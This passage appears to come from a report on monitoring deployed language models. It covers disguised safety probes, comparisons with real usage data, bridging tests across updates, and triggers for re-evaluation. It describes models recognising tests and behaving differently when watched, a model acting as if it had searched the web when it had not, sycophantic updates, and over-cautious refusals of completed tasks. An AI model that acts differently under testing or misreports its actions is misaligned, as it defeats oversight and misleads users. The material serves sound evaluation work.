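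Before using a set of probes, the tester can mix them with real conversations and ask a model to pick out the tests. If the model flags probes about as often as real conversations, the probes are reasonably well disguised. The tester should do this with an open model on a local machine, because using the provider's own model would send the provider the probes and reveal that they are tests.

Real use is the best source of realistic probes. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used records of AI Security Institute staff working with Claude Code as examples of real coding sessions. A university or company could do the same with its own staff's consent, after removing confidential information.

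When the tester tracks a conventional and a disguised series side by side, both should contain versions of the same requests. Suppose the model keeps refusing 95 per cent of the conventional requests, while its refusals of the disguised ones fall from 93 to 88 per cent. A tester using only the conventional series would miss the change, but the gap between the two series has grown from 2 to 7 percentage points. Detecting that growth with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false alarm rate takes about 830 independent prompts in each series and each period. Detecting the fall in the disguised series alone takes only about 540, because chance affects two refusal rates instead of four.

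A constant gap in refusal rates between disguised and undisguised requests is harder to interpret. Disguised requests may get fewer refusals because the model does not recognise them as tests, or because the harmful purpose is less obvious in a friendly conversation. Human raters can help by judging whether the harmful purpose is equally clear in both versions.

### Comparing tests with real conversations

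Providers can also compare test results with actual use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They used software to remove identifying information and published only overall rates.

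Their method also works before a release. They cut off a real conversation after a user's message, let the new model write the next answer, and have another model check that answer for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The rate at which GPT-5.2 flagged these simulated conversations as tests was much closer to its rate for real conversations than to its rate for conventional tests.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results from real use. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time. On the types of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the usual prompts. But across all 20 behaviours, it did not reliably beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same.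 Its worst error was on a behaviour in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Outsiders do not have these conversations, but they can use WildChat. Predictions from 100,000 WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. They correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time. This is useful for a rough estimate, but for regular checks on a deployed system, it would be better if the provider published rates from real use each month and an independent assessor could verify them. These rates should be compared with test results from the same weeks, because Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied considerably during the life of a single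 release.

### Lessons from malware analysis

For decades, security analysts have dealt with software that recognises when it is being tested. They run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the programs cannot do lasting damage. Malicious programs look for signs of the sandbox and may crash, stall or imitate a harmless program if they find any. Aonzo and colleagues describe a long contest in which analysts made their sandboxes more realistic and malicious programs became better at detecting them.

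Aonzo and colleagues recommend that testers list everything an AI agent could observe about its surroundings, including files, running programs and the clock. They say testers should let the agent use realistic tools but block any action that cannot be undone, and should treat it as a warning sign if the agent repeatedly checks its environment. They also call for unpredictable audits after release.

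Another recommendation is to run the same tasks in several versions of the environment and report the worst result. This is prudent for safety, but the result needs correcting for chance. If the true refusal rate is 95 per cent in all five versions and each run has 400 prompts, the lowest of the five results will average about 93.7 per cent. Repeating the worst version with new prompts shows whether it is really worse.

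OpenAI's work shows that realistic environments for agents are possible, at least for a company with enough data. Williams and colleagues simulated tool responses in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulation was basic. When the simulation drew on the original code, records of earlier tool use and other information, the model chose the simulated session 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

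### Limits of covert testing

The case for secrecy is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities, but these are also the hardest to keep secret, because a convincing request for help with a cyberattack looks like misuse. If the provider blocks the request, the tester learns about the safeguards but not about what the model can do without them. Covert tests are therefore better suited to everyday safety behaviour, such as warnings, honesty and refusals of mildly harmful requests. To test the most dangerous capabilities, testers usually need the provider's agreement, though they can still disguise the tests from the model.

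Making a test more realistic also gives the tester less control, since a natural conversation, unlike a benchmark question, may have no single correct answer. Realistic tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, a tester with 3,000 ordinary conversations would expect to find about one case, and would find none about a third of the time. Conventional tests produce more cases by provoking bad behaviour, so they remain necessary even when the model recognises them.

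A system that behaves well under every cue the tester has varied may still react to one that nobody has tried, such as a date, a language or the length of a conversation. Testers can reduce this risk by trying new cues, but not by doing more runs with the same ones.

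## Handling retraining and updates

A provider can legitimately replace a model and change every measure in its profile at once, so a departure from the baseline is not suspicious in itself. An athlete, by contrast, keeps the same body through training. A month at high altitude raises haemoglobin, but physiologists know the direction and rough size of the effect, so the passport's limits can allow for it. Nobody can predict the effects of retraining a language model this way. On the prime-number questions described earlier, for example, GPT-4's score fell between March and June 2023 while GPT-3.5's rose.

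When test results shift, the tester has to find out whether the provider changed the system and then decide how much of the old profile still applies.

### From an alarm to an explanation

The tester should rule out errors in the test before contacting the provider:

1. Repeat the test on the same day, with fixed and fresh prompts, from the original account and from a second one. If only one account shows the shift, the provider may be routing the two differently.
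2. Run the same script on a frozen local model. If that model's score has moved too, the fault is in the script or the scoring.
3. Test other hosts of the same weights. If only one host has changed, the likely cause is its software, hardware or filters.
4. Read the provider's changelog, and compare its documentation with the copies saved at earlier runs.
5. Ask the provider.
6. Classify the change as declared, undeclared or unexplained.

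Comparing hosts would have helped in August 2025, when a routing fault at Anthropic affected far more requests on its own service than on Google's. An empty changelog is much weaker evidence, because only two of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined flag changes relevant to safety in their release notes, though eight publish them.

A tester who asks the provider about a shift should give the endpoint, the time and size of the shift, and two or three example prompts, but keep the other prompts private. Many providers will not give a useful answer, and the cheapest checks cannot identify the cause on their own. For example, Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that log probability tracking does not distinguish new hardware from a new model.

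| Class | What the tester knows | What to do with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The provider has publicly linked the change to a version and a date | Link the old and new versions if both are available |
| Undeclared | The provider confirms a change privately, or technical evidence points to one, but there is no public notice | Keep the old limits and report the change |
| Unexplained | Repeated tests confirm the shift, but the cause is unknown | Keep the old limits and continue the investigation |

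The classes describe how much the public knows about a change. A declared update can make a system less safe, and an unexplained shift may come from a harmless hardware replacement. If the class changes later, for example because the provider publishes a notice after several weeks, the record should show both dates.

### Continue, restart or link

A tester who continues the profile keeps the old baseline and limits. This is right for an undeclared or unexplained change, because a new baseline would treat the shift as normal and stop the alarm. It is also reasonable after a declared update that makes no important difference.

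A non-inferiority test can show that an update has not lowered a model's score by more than a margin the tester chose in advance. The new version passes only if the data rule out a larger fall. Finding no difference between the versions is not enough, since a small battery misses most small differences. Suppose the true refusal rate for harmful requests is 95 per cent for both versions and the margin is 2 points. The tester then needs about 1,470 independent prompts per version for an 80 per cent chance of a pass, with a 5 per cent risk of passing a version whose rate has fallen by the full 2 points.

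Restarting means collecting a new baseline. The tester must do this if the old version is no longer available or the two systems are too different to compare. But a normal baseline of twenty runs would take ten months at two runs a month. DeepSeek moved its alias deepseek-chat to a new release about every two months, so a tester who restarted each time would never have finished a baseline at that rate of testing.

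The tester can shorten the wait by running the battery several times in the first days and borrowing the run-to-run standard deviation *σ* from the old version. If *n* runs of the new version average *x̄*, the three-standard-deviation limits for its next score are

$$\bar x\pm 3\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac1n}$$

After four runs, these limits are only 12 per cent wider than they would be if the tester knew the new average exactly. The limits will be too narrow if the new version's scores vary more than the old version's did, and the tester can check for this as results accumulate.

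The third treatment is to link the two parts of the profile with a bridging test, in which the tester runs the old and new versions on the same battery at the same time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly uses bridging studies to regulate modifications to drugs, as *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) notes.

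Suppose that on the day of a release the old snapshot scores 92 and the new one 88. A month later, the new snapshot scores 85. The total fall of 7 points has two parts:

$$92-85=(92-88)+(88-85)=4+3$$

The update accounts for 4 points. The other 3 appeared afterwards and need an explanation if they exceed sampling error. With 400 independent prompts per run, the standard error of the 3-point difference is 2.4 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. With 2,000 prompts per run, chance would produce one less than 1 per cent of the time. Using the same prompts in both runs usually reduces the number of prompts needed.

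If the old snapshot is still available, the tester can retest it after the month. A score of 89 would mean both versions had lost 3 points, so the cause is probably something they share, such as a safety classifier or the test script. A score of 92 would suggest that the cause is the new snapshot or the servers that run it.

The estimate of the update's effect has sampling error. With 400 independent prompts, the standard error of the 4-point difference is 2.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 0 to 8 points. Both versions may be available for only a few weeks, and every later explanation depends on this one measurement, so it makes sense to use a much larger battery for it. With 3,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.8 points.

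Even when a bridging test explains a fall in score, customers of the new version still get a system that scores 4 points lower. The tester should report this even if the provider declared the update.

The same method works when the tester has to replace the battery, for example because every model now passes it. The tester runs the old and new batteries on one snapshot on the same day and records the difference. But errors accumulate when the tester adds up successive differences. If each has a standard error of 0.8 points, the sum of ten has a standard error of about 2.5. The tester can avoid this by keeping some of the original prompts in every battery and comparing results on those directly.

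### Small losses that add up

Restarting the profile at every release is unsafe even if each new baseline is accurate. Suppose a tester accepts any update that lowers the score by no more than 2 points. Ten updates that each lower it by 1 point will all pass, lowering the score by 10 points in total. If the tester also compares each version with a fixed reference, such as the first version's score, the third update will exceed the limit.

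Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". It can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng and colleagues simulated the same problem for medical software that can change after approval. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update could pass if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved.

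In one simulation, the developer repeatedly proposed versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Under a policy that compared each proposal only with the last approved version, an average of about nine updates passed, and sensitivity fell from 79 to 72 per cent. Sensitivity stayed at about 78 per cent under a policy that compared proposals with the original version, and under a stricter policy that compared them with every version approved so far.

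Using a fixed reference can also allow updates to undo earlier gains. In simulations where the models improved for a time and then alternated between decline and improvement, the original version had a sensitivity of only 70 per cent, so later versions could lose much of their improvement and still pass. The final sensitivity was 75 per cent when the original was the only reference and about 80 per cent when proposed updates also had to match later approved versions. A tester should therefore compare each new model with both the first version and the best one since.

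The best earlier score is partly luck, so the tester should run that version again before making it a reference.

Feng and colleagues invented the developer's behaviour in these simulations, so the results show how a decline can happen but not how often real products decline. The simulations also show a drawback of strict rules. When every proposed update was a large improvement, the strictest policy approved about three updates, while the policy that compared updates only with the original approved 16. The software ended up equally good under both, but its average sensitivity over the whole period was 75 per cent under the strict policy and 78 per cent under the looser one. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software comprehensively every couple of years, with automatic rules for the updates in between.

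They also describe how some medical manufacturers have modified products partly because competitors find it hard to compare their own products with one that keeps changing. An AI provider would gain the same advantage over a tester who restarted the profile at every release, whether or not the provider intended it.

### Better averages, broken answers

An update can raise the average score and still break many things that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted "negative flips", questions that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new one got wrong. They studied successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This table gives some of their results:

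| Update | Test | Change in average accuracy | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (25%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +12.7 points | 132 of 559 (24%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |
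| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | HumanEval, programming | +1.2 points | 15 of 125 (12%) |

In the first row, the new model failed 365 questions that the old model had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 428 that the old model had missed. More than a quarter of the 3,000 results changed, although the average rose by only 2 points.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On MMLU-Pro, the flips were concentrated among questions on which the old model had low confidence. On HumanEval, its confidence did not predict well which answers would break, so difficulty explains less of the loss there. Sheng and Lu took one answer per question with Qwen3's reasoning mode off, and larger commercial models may behave differently. But the study is good evidence that a higher average score does not guarantee that an existing application will keep working.

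After a bridging test, the tester should compare the two versions prompt by prompt. Thirty new failures may matter little if they are scattered across the battery, but would need urgent attention if they were all on questions about medicine doses.

Chishti and colleagues propose release checks for companies that build on a model. The company writes a "production contract" of measurable requirements, tests each category of risk separately and adopts a new version of the model only if it passes a "compatibility gate". Their example is an assistant that writes code for databases. More than 95 per cent of its database code must pass the tests, all of its structured data must have the right format, and none of its code may have a security flaw. If a version fails, the company can adapt its prompts, change its own software or go back to an earlier model, and then test again.

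Their small trial with Claude models found failures that an average can hide. One version wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, two changed the type of error the code reported, and three, because of security concerns, returned empty data for a task that an older model had completed. Any of these changes could stop a program that depended on the earlier behaviour.

Absolute thresholds also need care. If a model gets the format right 99 per cent of the time, a gate that requires 100 correct answers out of 100 will block it 63 per cent of the time. A model that produces no security flaws in 100 tests could still produce them up to about 3 per cent of the time. The company also needs a fixed snapshot to stay on while it decides, because a gate is useless if the provider changes the model behind an alias before the company has tested the new one.

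Retraining can weaken a model's safety behaviour even if nobody meant to change it. Chauvin and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model in one domain affects its answers in others, and cite research by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning compromised the safety of models even when users did not intend it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example from a deployed product. Updates can also make a model more cautious, as when GPT-4 became more reluctant to answer sensitive questions in 2023. A tester should therefore run the safety probes after any retraining, even if the provider describes the update as an improvement in programming ability.

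Sheng and Lu also tried to repair negative flips by sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. In one of three trials this raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or only about three programming tasks. In the other two, the method lost at least as many correct answers from the new model as it repaired. The method works only while the old model is available, and computing its risk signals requires access to the models' internal workings, so customers of closed models cannot use them.

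### Retired snapshots, gradual rollouts and user memory

A bridging test requires the old version, so the tester has to prepare before the provider retires it. The tester can rescore saved answers at any time but cannot send new prompts to a retired model, so a last large run should include the prompts planned for future batteries. If the weights are public, the tester can keep a copy, although it will lack the provider's filters and serving software.

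Another host may still offer the old version. A tester who moves to that host should test the new model there too. Otherwise, the bridging test will mix the effect of the update with the effect of the host.

Some providers do not return an error when a user requests a retired model. According to Groq's documentation, requests for certain older models automatically go to newer ones. A monitoring script that didn't check the model name in every response would keep running and add the new model's results to the old model's profile.

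During a gradual rollout, two versions of a model run under one name. If the old version scores 92, the new one scores 88 and a quarter of requests reach the new one, the average will be 91. As the new version's share of requests grows, the average falls towards 88, which can look like slow drift. If the provider moves whole accounts instead, each account's score drops suddenly, but on different days. Testing from several accounts helps to distinguish these patterns. Where log probabilities are available, they may fall into two clusters that show which version answered each request.

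The tester should leave results from the rollout period out of both versions' baselines. These results can still be useful for a chat application, where customers often cannot choose a version. If some accounts have the new version and others still have the old one, the tester can compare the two versions on the same day. This is a rough bridging test, since the accounts may differ in other ways.

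Some chat applications have a memory feature that saves details from earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts, so two accounts can get different answers from the same model version. A monitoring account's own history can therefore affect its results. After a year of harmful test requests, the system may justifiably respond more cautiously to that account than to others. An update to the memory feature could also change the answers for long-standing users without affecting new ones.

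The tester can separate these effects by running two series of tests. One uses a fresh account with no memory, and the other uses a fresh account in which the tester replays the same scripted conversations before each run. If only the second series shifts after an update, the change probably involves memory. The second series still covers only one invented history, so testers need several scripts to learn how the system treats different kinds of user.

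### Rules on when to test again

Outside testers can choose when to run a battery, but providers also need rules on which of their own changes require a new evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences:

- A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation. It applies if a benchmark result shifts beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed safety battery, or a dangerous capability appears that the system did not have before.
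- A drift trigger requires the provider to update its documentation. It applies if answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold, for example in the distribution of their embeddings.
- A component trigger requires the provider to log and disclose the change within a fixed time. It applies to changes in parts such as the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools or the computing budget for each answer.

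The triggers complement each other. A capability trigger based on OpenAI's existing tests would probably not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o, because none of those tests measured sycophancy. A drift trigger might have caught it, since it does not require knowing in advance which property will change. A component trigger covers an altered classifier that the test battery does not test.

The capability trigger is partly circular, however, because a provider cannot know that a benchmark result has shifted without running the benchmark. The rule therefore still requires some test after every change. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and have not calibrated them. They also warn that providers may optimise for a fixed set of tests while the system drifts in ways those tests do not measure. Rotating the tests and giving qualified outsiders private tests to run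 would reduce this problem.

European rules are less specific. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats model evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle" and recognises the importance of continuously assessing whether safeguards work. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must carry out the code's risk management process before major decisions, such as releasing a new model or making "a significant update of an existing one". Abraham and Bucknall object that governance frameworks rarely tie terms such as "significant" to clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold for substantial modifications, but it is based on computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning, whereas rewriting a system prompt takes almost no computing power and can change every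 answer.

US rules for medical devices, by contrast, settle in advance which changes a manufacturer may make. The FDA traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms and required a new review for later updates. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can instead submit a plan for updating the AI software in a device. The agency first issued this guidance in December 2024 and published the current version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

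Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of such a plan: the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised a device with its plan, the manufacturer does not have to submit a new marketing application for each change the plan covers, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

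A retraining plan works best for a product with a narrow purpose. Feng and colleagues give the example of ContaCT, software that looks for blocked large blood vessels in brain scans. In the manufacturer's evaluation, it had a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 89 per cent. A plan could allow the company to retrain the software on more scans, provided that neither figure fell by more than a stated margin on new cases. A general-purpose language model cannot be assessed with such a short list of measures, and nobody can list in advance everything retraining might affect.

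An AI provider could still write such a plan for narrower, recurring changes like new serving software, lower numerical precision or edits to a system prompt. The plan would list the permitted changes, the test battery, the acceptable margin and the steps to take after a failure. It should also include a fixed reference for comparison, to catch decline that builds up over successive changes.

| Rule | What sets it off | What it requires | Main weakness |
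|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | A measured shift in ability or refusals | Full re-evaluation | Somebody has to test first |
| Drift trigger | A broad shift in answers to fixed prompts | Updated documentation | The shift may be harmless |
| Component trigger | A change to a part of the deployed system | Disclosure within a fixed time | No test of the effect |
| EU Code of Practice | A new model or a "significant" update | Risk management process | Unclear meaning of "significant" |
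| FDA change control plan | A planned modification | The tests set out in the plan | Hard to apply to a general-purpose product |

### The cost of testing every change

The best argument for testing every change is that companies have often misjudged which changes matter. OpenAI did so with the sycophantic update, and Anthropic with the length instruction in Claude Code. Developers who skip tests for changes they consider minor will miss this kind of mistake.

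But fully evaluating every change would be impractical. If a provider makes 100 changes a year and each evaluation takes a week, one team would need almost two years to test them all. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that continuous testing adds computing costs and complexity, and call for adaptive methods that reduce the cost while still covering the main risks. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist their proposal because it would increase compliance costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make changes.

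Delaying an update to test it can also be dangerous. When Grok was publishing hate speech in July 2025, every extra hour of testing before a fix would have prolonged the harm. A mandatory week of tests would have delayed OpenAI's stopgap against flattery in ChatGPT by a week.

A provider could avoid most of the cost of full evaluations by running a short screening battery after every change and a full evaluation only if the screen finds a shift. With 100 harmless changes a year, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would trigger about five unnecessary full evaluations. New weights should always get the full evaluation, since retraining can affect behaviour that a short battery does not cover. The screen will miss some small losses, so the provider should also run the full battery at fixed intervals and compare the result with the original reference.

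Urgent safety fixes need an exception that lets the provider act first and test afterwards. The provider could log the fix on the same day, run the screening battery within 24 hours and complete the full evaluation within a week. Without deadlines, a provider could call any change a safety fix to avoid testing it. Returning to a version that already passed evaluation is usually safer than writing a new patch. It still needs a check, because withdrawing a change may not restore the old behaviour, as with Grok in April 2025.
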